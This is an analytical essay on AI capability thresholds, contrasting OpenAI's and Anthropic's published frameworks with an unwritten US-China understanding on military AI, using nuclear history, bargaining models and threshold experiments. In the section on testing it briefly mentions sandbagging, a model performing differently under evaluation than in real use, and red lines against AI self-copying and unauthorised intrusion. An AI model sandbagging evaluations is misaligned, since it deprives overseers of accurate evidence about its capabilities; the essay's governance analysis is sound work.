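# Written and unwritten thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

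## The two ways of setting a limit, and the terms needed to compare them

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI system at which a company has to add security, delay a release or stop training, or a government has to step in. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds in policies. Other limits on dangerous technology are understandings that the parties act on but have not recorded in an agreed text. States have had such understandings about nuclear weapons for decades, and in 2026 the leaders of the United States and China appear to have reached one about AI.

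OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, sets a cybersecurity threshold called Critical. A model meets the threshold if, with tools attached, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention. A model also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI says it will then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was the first of its models to meet this threshold.

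Eleven weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI to the television channel CNBC. He said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

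The contrast is slightly imprecise because OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, while Bessent described a limit on what armed forces do with models. Armed forces could keep to that limit however capable the models became. An unreleased text may also exist, since the two delegations may have kept notes or exchanged a paper. On the public record, though, OpenAI has supplied a definition that outsiders can dispute, while the two governments have supplied only an official's remark on television.

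### What the terms mean

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, calls capability thresholds tripwires and makes them part of if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary. This form is useful because it splits a limit into two parts that can fail separately. For example, a company may describe X without specifying Y. This was roughly the case for OpenAI's Critical level in 2025, when the company had described the capability but not yet the safeguards, so a halt took their place.

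A safety framework is a company policy that pairs thresholds with safeguards in this way. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. High covers abilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical covers abilities that open up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

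A red line is a threshold whose crossing someone has declared unacceptable, usually with a stated or implied consequence. Many capability thresholds are milder. For example, OpenAI can still sell a model that crosses its High threshold once the safeguards are ready. Writers on AI also use "red line" for limits on conduct. *AI red lines*, written for the World Economic Forum by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, distinguishes unacceptable uses of AI by people from unacceptable behaviour by the systems, such as copying themselves or breaking into computers without authorisation. A model that is able to break into a bank's computers may never do so, which means it can pass a capability threshold without crossing the corresponding red line on behaviour.

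Latent capability is the ability to produce or use something dangerous soon, held by an actor that has not yet done so. The standard example is a state that can enrich uranium but has not built a bomb. An AI developer that has trained a model with strong attack skills and kept it in-house is similar in that outsiders have to judge its intentions as well as its equipment. The comparison is imperfect because a trained model is a set of numbers, its weights, and a thief who copies them skips the work of training. Karnofsky lists protecting the weights against determined thieves among the mitigations that could take long preparation.

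A capability evaluation is a test meant to show whether an AI system can do a specified dangerous thing. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. A company's evaluation of its own model does not by itself give a rival, a regulator or the public any way to confirm the result. OpenAI's framework, for example, relies on three bodies within the company. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

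Evaluations can also be inconclusive, and the developer then has to decide whether to treat the threshold as reached. Doing so because tests cannot rule it out is a precautionary determination. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Its September announcement, which followed more evaluations, made the stronger claim that OpenAI believed the model did meet the threshold.

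### Written, public, precise, binding

When people call a limit "formal" or "clear", they may mean that somebody wrote it down, that outsiders can read or hear it, that it is exact, or that it is binding. A limit has some of these properties without the others more often than one might expect.

Whether a limit is written down is separate from whether it is public. A president can set a private written limit in a letter that stays secret for years. Bessent's remarks are an example of a public limit that, as far as outsiders know, nobody wrote down.

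Publishing a threshold does not make it precise either. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Karnofsky had already objected to similar wording in the company's earlier framework because it left so much room for interpretation about how to test for it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, takes a vaguer position. It gives the company's core belief as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people", but that phrase does not specify a measure of ability or a level.

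OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement can be met in either of two ways. The numerical condition is that AI causes a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. The other condition is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", with no number attached. OpenAI aptly labels the numerical condition a lagging indicator and the agent a leading one. The number leaves less room for argument, but people can confirm that it has been reached only after months of very fast progress. The agent might give earlier warning, but people would have to argue about what counts as superhuman. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose comparable threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, declared it met in November 2026 based on what it expected from future models.

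A limit can be called binding because a court or regulator will enforce it, because the actor has promised to keep it, or because someone stronger has threatened to punish a breach. A company's framework can combine the first two. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, and explained how its practices align with emerging legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and a code of practice under the EU's AI Act. It added that the Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Those extra practices bind OpenAI only as long as it chooses to keep them.

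The table sets out four combinations. Three of the examples are nuclear, because states have had far longer to try out limits on nuclear capability than on AI. Two of those three refer to enrichment, which means raising the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons need around 90 per cent.

| Combination | Example | Written? | Public? | Precise? | What makes it bind? |
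|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published but vague | OpenAI's High threshold for biology: "meaningful" help to a novice | Yes | Yes | No | The company's own policy |
| Private but numerical | President Reagan's 1984 letter asking Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent | Yes | Not at the time | Yes | American leverage over Pakistan |
| Unwritten but understood | The 1969 understanding by which the United States tolerated an undeclared Israeli nuclear capability | No agreed text | Not at the time | Partly | The interest of both sides in keeping it |
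| Published and checked | The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, with a 3.67 per cent cap on enrichment and international inspectors | Yes | Yes | Yes | A political commitment with sanctions behind it |

A limit can be written, public, exact and binding even if no outsider can check whether the actor keeps to it, so checking is separate from these four properties of the wording.

### Who sets the limit, and for whom

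The same threshold works differently depending on who sets it and for whom. When a company sets a limit for itself, it writes the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and loses money if the threshold is crossed. The main argument for this arrangement is that the company knows its own models better than anyone else does. The worry is that it can also change the threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, after Astra had neared the Critical level.

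A government that sets a limit for a company can separate those roles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation to do this at the end of November 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release. The advantage is that the firm with the most to lose would no longer make the final decision, but the regulator would need access and expertise that are now mostly inside the firms.

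States usually have no shared regulator to appeal to. A state that sets a limit for a rival has to monitor the rival, decide whether it has crossed the limit, and bear the burden of responding, while the rival has a strong incentive to hide how close it is to doing so. Under the kind of mutual restraint that Bessent described, each side limits itself in exchange for the other's restraint, so suspicion of cheating can end the bargain even if neither side has cheated.

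### Three tests

The rest of the comparison comes down to three questions about any limit, written or not.

Limits of either kind can be compared by whether they last under pressure. A threshold is easy to keep while no system is near it, and harder to keep when a model approaches it, when a rival pulls ahead or when the actor badly wants what it forbids. A revision doesn't by itself show that a threshold gave way to pressure, because a company may revise it to loosen it, to tighten it or to replace wording that proved untestable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. When thresholds are published, readers can at least compare the old version with the new one. An unwritten limit can change without any record, and each party may come to believe that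 the other changed it.

The parties to the Shenzhen agreement may not mean the same thing by it. Bessent gave CNBC two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, the limit applies to major military operations, a much smaller class. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control", a phrase that need not refer to military use. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime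 pressure.

Published wording has this problem too. The World Economic Forum group asks that red lines be well defined and measurable, but concedes that its own example, a ban on advising on weapons of mass destruction, is hard to define clearly because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge.

Karnofsky explains why it gets harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold as models improve. A model that fails an easy test, such as answering questions about chemical weapons, is probably far from being able to guide an amateur through making one, so easy tests can reassure people about weak models. Once models pass these tests, the results no longer offer reassurance, but they aren't a clear sign of danger either. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. For instance, a model might have to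 guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as making a chemical weapon. A model that passed under controlled conditions might still not add to risk in the real world, but no practical test could settle the question. Karnofsky thinks that developers should then arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act on that assumption. This reasoning assumes that the model tries to do well on the tests. OpenAI lists sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than under real conditions, among the abilities that could undermine evaluations.

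It also matters who can tell that a model has crossed a limit. A developer may know months before a rival government does, and a limit between governments depends on what the rival can find out.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Bargaining theory can show what parties with given aims and information would do, and whether leaving a limit vague could ever serve them better than stating it, but not that real leaders have those aims. Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can change only the wording of a threshold and watch what people do. But the participants are usually students or survey respondents playing for small stakes, and nobody knows how well their behaviour predicts a cabinet's decisions.

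Nuclear history involves real stakes but offers very few cases. The known secret understandings may not resemble the rest, because historians learn of them mainly through declassified memos and later interviews. Restraint is also ambiguous evidence, because two states that both hold back may have an understanding or may each have their own reasons.

Company documents are better evidence of what a firm has promised than of what it will do. Its conduct is a better guide to that, though its motives remain unclear. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, as Mathur reported. Outsiders have little beyond his account to help them judge whether the company was applying a limit.

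Agreements between governments show what each side was willing to sign or, if unwritten, what one side was willing to announce. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail about their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them. Such an announcement is evidence of willingness to talk and very little else. Tests of detection can establish that a method catches a dangerous ability the testers already know is there, but they provide much less evidence about abilities nobody has thought to look for.

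## What bargaining theory predicts for stated and unstated limits

### Limits that settle without words

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had arranged nothing and could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither answer is better in itself than the alternatives, but each works because each person expects the other to expect it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and he argued in that book and in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies settle on limits in war in much the same way.

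Thomas Schelling called this tacit bargaining, which the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke define as trying to influence another state's choices through behaviour rather than diplomatic exchange (quoted in Lipson, *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, 1991). During the Korean War, for example, the United States never bombed air bases in China. Chinese aircraft flying from Manchuria touched their wheels down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that the raids counted as coming from North Korea. Schelling described this routine in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005).

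A border works well as an unspoken limit because both sides can see whether an army has crossed it, and nobody has to explain why the limit lies there and not ten miles further on. Schelling made the same point about poison gas in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but they would have to talk to agree on "some gas", because that limit leaves open how much, where and against whom.

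The nuclear taboo, the widely shared inhibition against using nuclear weapons in war, is the best-known limit of this sort. By the end of the 1950s, nuclear weapons could be made with smaller yields than the largest conventional bombs. The inhibition covered these small weapons too, which suggests that it was not about the amount of damage. According to Schelling, the reasoning was that once one side had used any nuclear weapon, neither would have a natural place to stop. Opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon designed to kill by radiation with comparatively little blast, feared that commanders would be tempted to use it and that its use would blur the line for all other nuclear weapons.

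The taboo on using nuclear weapons also survived an attempt to abolish it in writing. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to be rid of it, and in 1953 Eisenhower approved a policy document that treated nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Schelling argues that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones because they exist in people's minds rather than on "destructible paper". They may also grow stronger with age. When Lyndon Johnson spoke in 1964 of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, Schelling took him to be describing an investment that a president would throw away by using the weapons.

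Much of this restraint may have other explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union each had reason to fear retaliation, so wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan, are more telling. No nuclear-armed state has yet had to choose between using its weapons and accepting its own destruction. Lipson warns more generally that apparent cooperation may only be each side separately doing what suits it. The taboo can also weaken. Schelling, following the historian McGeorge Bundy, thought that Dulles saw the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly as a chance to make atomic bombs internationally acceptable. More recently, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* warned that states are making nuclear weapons legitimate again in their security policies. Still, the record of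 non-use since 1945 is impressive for a limit that the nuclear powers never wrote into a treaty among themselves.

### Capabilities that rise by degrees

AI capability looks like a poor candidate for a limit of this kind. The whole world would notice a breach of the nuclear taboo, but a model crosses a capability threshold inside a company's data centre, usually by being somewhat more reliable than the previous model at the same tasks. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is reached when progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, but the important effects would be nearly the same at a quarter. If Schelling's account is right, two governments that had only a tacit understanding against "too much" automation of AI research would have no obvious point at which to set the limit, and each could place it just above the level its own companies had reached.

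He was not writing about AI, so applying his argument to it is an extrapolation. AI does have some qualitative distinctions that an unwritten limit could use. One is whether a human takes part. The Shenzhen understanding on military operations depends on this distinction, and OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity requires attacks "without human intervention". Another is whether a company has published a model's weights, which outsiders can at least see. The level of a skilled human might also serve as a focal point, as round numbers do in haggling over a price.

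But these breaks are less clear in testing than they are on paper. A model might complete an attack without help in one attempt out of fifty, and its successor in one out of five. Someone then has to decide what success rate counts as being able to do it, which is again a choice of a point on a scale. "Human level" is similarly unclear, because a model may surpass the best humans at finding software flaws long before it matches them at planning an operation. A limit on capability is therefore likely to need a number or a test procedure, and two parties are unlikely to arrive at the same one without writing it down.

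### How likely detection has to be

Once both parties have found a limit, they also need a reason to keep to it. A repeated game shows how that reason depends on detecting violations. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose two developers, or two governments, agree to stay below a threshold. In each round, which might be a year, each receives R = 3 if both comply. A party that secretly crosses the threshold receives T = 5 for that round. If the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and each receives P = 1 per round from the next round onwards. Each party values a payoff one round away at d = 0.9 of the same payoff today.

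Complying for ever is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.9² × 3 and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d) = 30. Living with a collapsed agreement is worth P/(1 − d) = 10. Now let q be the chance that the other side detects a violation in the round when it happens. A party that cheats once gets 5 immediately. From the next round it faces a collapsed agreement with probability q and a surviving one with probability 1 − q, so cheating is worth:

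5 + 0.9 × [10q + 30(1 − q)] = 32 − 18q

Complying pays if 30 is at least 32 − 18q, which means that q must be at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. In general, the condition is:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

The same condition applies to a party that plans to cheat in every round until it is caught. So the agreement can survive quite poor monitoring if both sides care about the future and would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed.

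The wording of a limit matters because a party can detect an act without recognising it as a violation. Lipson's example is the CIA and Israel's Mossad, which share intelligence while also spying on each other, so it can be unclear when ordinary spying becomes cheating. The two countries signed secret accords from 1951 onwards partly to clarify this, but doubts remained. If the parties to the game recognise only half of the violations they detect, the chance that cheating ends the agreement is q/2, and the required q doubles to about 22 per cent.

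Vague wording can also lead one side to accuse the other falsely. Suppose that in each round an honest party faces a 5 per cent risk of an accusation that ends the agreement. The value V of complying then satisfies V = 3 + 0.9 × [0.95V + 0.05 × 10], which gives V = 3.45/0.145, or about 24 instead of 30. Because complying is worth less, the total chance that a cheat brings the agreement down must rise to about 21 per cent to deter cheating. Downs and Rocke studied a related problem and, in Lipson's summary, show how uncertainty about a rival's strategy, preferences and actions may produce arms races that neither side intended.

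Parties that assume the worst, rather than giving suspects the benefit of the doubt, let fewer real violations pass but make more false accusations. Clearer wording can reduce both errors. Milder punishment is another option, but it has its own drawback, as the table shows for a five-round suspension instead of a permanent collapse.

| Change to the example | Chance needed per round to make cheating unprofitable |
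|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Parties recognise only half of detected violations | 22% |
| Honest parties face a 5% risk of false accusation | 21%, counting false accusations |
| Detection leads to a five-round suspension, not collapse | 27% |
| Secretly crossing pays 11 instead of 5 | 44% |
| A payoff next round is worth half as much as one today | 100% |

The last two rows matter most for AI. If crossing the threshold first would bring a very large advantage, T rises, and once it exceeds 21 in this example, even certain detection does not deter crossing. A developer that expects the race to be decided soon also has little reason to value later rounds. The game is also optimistic in assuming that collapse returns both sides to an equal footing at 1 each, because a party that has secretly trained a dangerous model still has it after the other side finds out.

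### Why states leave agreements informal

States often do without clarity and detection, even though both help a great deal. Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose soft law (commitments short of full legal obligation) or leave out monitoring and dispute resolution, when promises between states are already hard to enforce.

Lipson argues that a treaty makes a promise credible by publicly staking a nation's reputation on it, which governments often want to avoid. An informal agreement needs no ratification. Leaders can conclude it quickly and quietly, and can change or abandon it later more easily than a treaty. Informal agreements can also settle major disputes. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis with one, which included a private American assurance about withdrawing missiles from Turkey.

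SALT II shows this flexibility. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union reciprocated. Ronald Reagan, who continued to criticise the treaty, confirmed this in 1982 but left it unclear which parts he would observe. He later accused the Soviet Union of testing a forbidden missile, and in 1986 he gave up the limits. Both governments had largely observed the treaty for several years, although it bound neither of them in the usual way. Because it was not in force, Reagan could abandon it without formally withdrawing.

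Such flexibility is attractive for AI, where a limit that makes sense this year may be obsolete the next, but informal deals make it harder to tell which partners will cheat. In *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, Verdier distinguishes partners who want to cooperate from partners who will always do better by cheating. A formal agreement helps to tell them apart because negotiating and ratifying it takes effort, and a government that intends to cheat has less reason to make that effort. An informal deal avoids this effort, so both kinds of partner can accept it equally easily. The Shenzhen understanding, which took neither government much effort to announce, has this weakness.

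Writing something down does not solve the problem by itself. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, a public text meant to set out how the superpowers would behave towards each other. Lipson notes that the political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement" because it was so vague. It also gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. Exact wording also need not be legally binding. A government that is unsure how burdensome a commitment will be may accept exact wording that does not bind it, or a binding duty in loose wording, where it would refuse a duty that was both exact and binding.

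Lawyers have a related argument about rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, has its content set before anyone acts, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves much of its content for a court to settle afterwards. In a 1992 economic analysis, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Writing a rule is therefore worth the expense when the same conduct recurs often, but when cases are rare and varied, it may be cheaper to judge each as it comes.

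Standards would seem to suit dangerous AI capabilities if there were a court to interpret them, because few models come near a threshold in any year and the next one may be dangerous in a way nobody described. Kaplow's comparison assumes such a court, which will eventually say what "excessive" meant, but states have none. Lipson points out that judges can fill gaps in a domestic contract, whereas incomplete international agreements stay incomplete. When a limit between governments is vague, the government under suspicion therefore has as good a claim to interpret it as its accuser. A company that publishes a vague threshold for itself also decides whether it has crossed it. This strengthens the argument for exact wording wherever there is no independent regulator, although exact wording has well-documented problems too.

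### How stated lines fail

A published limit on what is forbidden also indicates what is allowed. Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised American policy on Iran for treating enrichment above 90 per cent as the decisive sign, which gave the impression that Washington would tolerate work on warhead design. According to RAND, Russia, China and Iran have all exploited the room to act without triggering war with the United States, and have tried to widen it.

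In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes a crisis as one side setting red lines while the other looks for gains it can seize without crossing them. Political scientists usually describe a crisis as a contest of nerve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will fight. Altman calls a gain taken before the other side can react a *fait accompli*, and he identifies four weaknesses in red lines that invite one: a line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable.

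An arbitrary line does not fall on a natural break, so a challenger can step slightly over it and make the defender look unreasonable for responding to something so minor. This is Schelling's point about continuous scales, seen from the challenger's side. An imprecise line leaves it unclear where the limit is. One example is the American envoy Robert Malley's warning, quoted in Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?*, that the United States would not sit idly by if Iran got "too close for comfort".

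An incomplete line can be exact and still leave another route open. India called its 1974 nuclear test a peaceful nuclear explosion, which avoided any objection confined to weapons. If a line is unverifiable, the defender cannot tell whether the other side has crossed it. A ban on uranium enrichment is harder to verify than a ban on building large reactors, because a small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking building.

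An AI threshold can have any of these weaknesses, and fixing one may worsen another. If OpenAI replaced "meaningful" help to a novice with a score on a named test, the threshold would be precise but more arbitrary, and less complete if a model could be dangerous in ways the test did not measure. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, criticises a preference for tangible indicators in nuclear policy because it draws attention away from the other side's aims. The same objection applies to test scores. Choosing where to put the line involves a similar trade-off. Hymans and Gratias contrast Obama's line against an Iranian nuclear weapon with Benjamin Netanyahu's line against a nuclear weapons *capability*. Netanyahu's line would have given earlier warning but caused more argument about when Iran had reached it.

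Altman's evidence comes from case studies of the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, and from a record of land seizures since 1918. States gained territory far more often by *fait accompli* than by pressing another state to hand it over. Two-thirds of the seizures targeted a grey area, either a disputed stretch of border or an island between two countries, even though most territory is not in dispute. This evidence is about land, however, which does not move and whose holder is easy to see. Some challengers also cross even the clearest lines. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that Altman's later version of the argument assumes that states are reluctant to use force first, whereas India and Pakistan have been willing to do so.

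The second objection to stated lines is that they limit the choices of whoever draws them. Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, point out that an adversary can ignore a line and so force whoever drew it to act. According to slides published by NSI (2018), a clear declaratory policy is "no panacea" against *faits accomplis*, and tripwires often work better. A tripwire is a force stationed where an attacker would have to fight it, like the Western garrisons in Berlin during the Cold War. It makes a response likely regardless of declared policy, though placing it can be a provocation.

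### The line in Syria

*Red Lines for War* (2015) recounts that on 20 August 2012, during the Syrian civil war, President Obama told reporters his government had been "very clear to the Assad regime" about a red line. He was less clear about what would cross it, and spoke of seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving around or being used. He said this would change his calculus and have enormous consequences, but did not say what those consequences would be.

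Chemical weapons are a classic example of a difference in kind, so any use of them was a natural place for Obama's red line. His phrase "a whole bunch" made the line depend on quantity instead. In June 2013 the White House announced that Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons, including sarin, on a small scale several times in the previous year, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. Establishing this had taken months, while the Syrian government denied responsibility. Obama responded by increasing support for the opposition. Then, on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit suburbs of Damascus, killing 1,429 people according to the US government.

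Obama said he had decided to strike, but he asked Congress to authorise it first, and support there was doubtful. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical arsenal. In Geneva on 14 September, the American and Russian governments agreed on a written framework listing steps and dates, and the UN Security Council endorsed it. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

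Gould-Davies argues that red lines are rarely fixed features of a state's policy, and uses Syria as his example of how quickly a government can change its mind about what it will not accept. The red line failed to deter Assad, but the threat still had value after he crossed it. For about three weeks he could not be sure whether an attack was coming, and in that time the United States and Russia obtained the surrender of a large chemical arsenal without using force. A strike might not have achieved as much, because bombing chemical stores is dangerous and would probably have left many of them intact.

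The written deal was far more exact than Obama's remark, and outsiders could check it, but it had gaps one would expect from Altman's scheme. Chlorine has so many ordinary uses that nobody could remove it from Syria. Using it as a weapon remained illegal, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, found that attackers were doing so in 2014. Inspectors could also count what Syria had declared much more easily than they could find what it had not declared. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and a joint investigation by the UN and the organisation held the Syrian government responsible. Donald Trump, who had made no comparable public commitment, fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base that American officials said the attack had come from. A year later, after another chemical attack,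 in Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck again.

Syria therefore does not support a simple preference for either written or unwritten limits. The loosely worded line did not prevent the worst attack. The careful written deal removed most of the weapons but did not prevent later use. The president who eventually imposed punishment was not bound by the original line.

### When vagueness helps

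Supporters of deliberate ambiguity argue that a challenger who does not know where the limit is will stay well back from it. Whether this works depends on how much the challenger fears the response. Suppose a challenger can raise its capability to any level up to 14 and gains one unit for each level, and a defender will impose a penalty if the challenger passes a certain point. If the defender announces that point as 10, the challenger stops there as long as the penalty is larger than 4, the most it could gain by going on.

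Now suppose that the defender says nothing, and the rival thinks the point is equally likely to be anywhere between 6 and 14. With a penalty of 12, each further step adds more expected punishment than benefit, so the rival stops at 6, four levels below where the announced line would have held it. With a penalty of 6, each step adds more benefit than expected punishment, so the rival goes all the way to 14, four levels above the announced line. In this example, vagueness restrains a rival that expects severe punishment and emboldens one that expects moderate punishment, and a defender seldom knows for certain which kind it faces.

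Ambiguity can also let two governments agree on most of a problem while leaving aside a point on which neither can be seen to give way, and it spares the defender from having to act over a technical breach. Even so, Altman and Powers conclude that abandoning red lines "is not the answer". A defender can instead be exact about what it forbids and vague about how it will respond. The rival then has no grey area to exploit, and the defender keeps some freedom to fit its response to the circumstances. The North Atlantic Treaty is close to this pattern. It treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all, but commits each ally only to such action as it "deems necessary".

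All of these arguments assume that one party is trying to influence another. When an AI company sets a limit for itself, there is no rival to keep guessing, and doubt about the threshold or its consequences mostly gives the company more leeway. The case for strategic ambiguity therefore applies much better to what governments say to each other about AI than to company safety frameworks. A company might reasonably keep a threshold vague because it does not yet know how to measure the danger, but that is a reason to make the wording more precise as the tests improve.

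## What experiments and surveys show about clear and unclear thresholds

### A game about avoiding a shared loss

The best experimental evidence on vague thresholds comes from research on climate change. Economists wanted to know whether countries would cut emissions enough to avoid a tipping point, beyond which damage becomes abrupt and severe, if nobody knew exactly where it was. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg studied this question with a game played by groups of ten students. They returned to the question in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014) to find out how much uncertainty makes cooperation fail.

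Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for a common fund. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the fund paid 5 cents to each of the ten players, whoever had bought it. If the fund fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody lost money overall. In the simplest version the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. In the other four versions players knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value in the range equally likely. A computerised wheel picked the value after they had paid.

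Before paying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, but they were not binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money. In all, 500 students took part, with ten groups for each version.

| Where the threshold lay (chips) | Average pledge per player | Average payment per player | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
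|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 15.1 | 15.4 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 15.1 | 11.7 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 15.4 | 11.3 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 15.8 | 7.7 | None | 18% |

In the 145-to-155 version, the six groups that were not certain to be safe still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of being safe. When the range widened to 140 to 160, no group reached 140 chips, so none had any chance. The closest contributed 139. Cooperation therefore collapsed somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, rather than declining gradually as the threshold became less certain.

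### Why cooperation fails where it does

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a collapse at a width of 15.8 chips, a figure that can be worked out from the game's numbers.

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and a player expects the other nine to contribute 135. Buying the last 15 costs that player €6 and prevents a loss of €15, so even a selfish player would buy them if confident that the others will contribute. If the others contribute nothing, buying chips is a waste, so there is a second stable outcome in which nobody contributes. Economists call this a coordination problem. Everyone prefers the same outcome, but it is hard to be sure that the others will act on that preference.

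Without a threshold, players have the usual incentive to free-ride. Even a cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and gives the buyer back only 5, although it earns the group 50 cents in total.

An uncertain threshold can bring this temptation back. If the range is 10 chips wide, each extra chip inside it cuts the chance of disaster by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, and an expensive chip costs only 95 cents after the 5-cent return. If the range is 20 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by a twentieth, which is worth only 75 cents, so the player does better to leave it to someone else. The benefit equals the cost when the range is about 15.8 chips wide (15 divided by 0.95). The group would still gain from the purchase above that width. Even with the widest range, ten players who bought every chip they could would each have finished with €10, whereas ten who bought none would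 each have finished €4 down.

The earlier example of a rival facing an unannounced limit works the same way. In both cases, a little vagueness can encourage caution. Groups in the 145-to-155 version paid in slightly more on average than groups that knew the exact threshold, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

How vague a limit can be and still work therefore depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of restraint. If the loss had been €30 instead of €15, the break-even range would have been twice as wide. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold that triggers it, as Barrett and Dannenberg had already found in 2012. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because governments that disagree about how bad a dangerous capability would be might still cooperate if they agreed on where it began.

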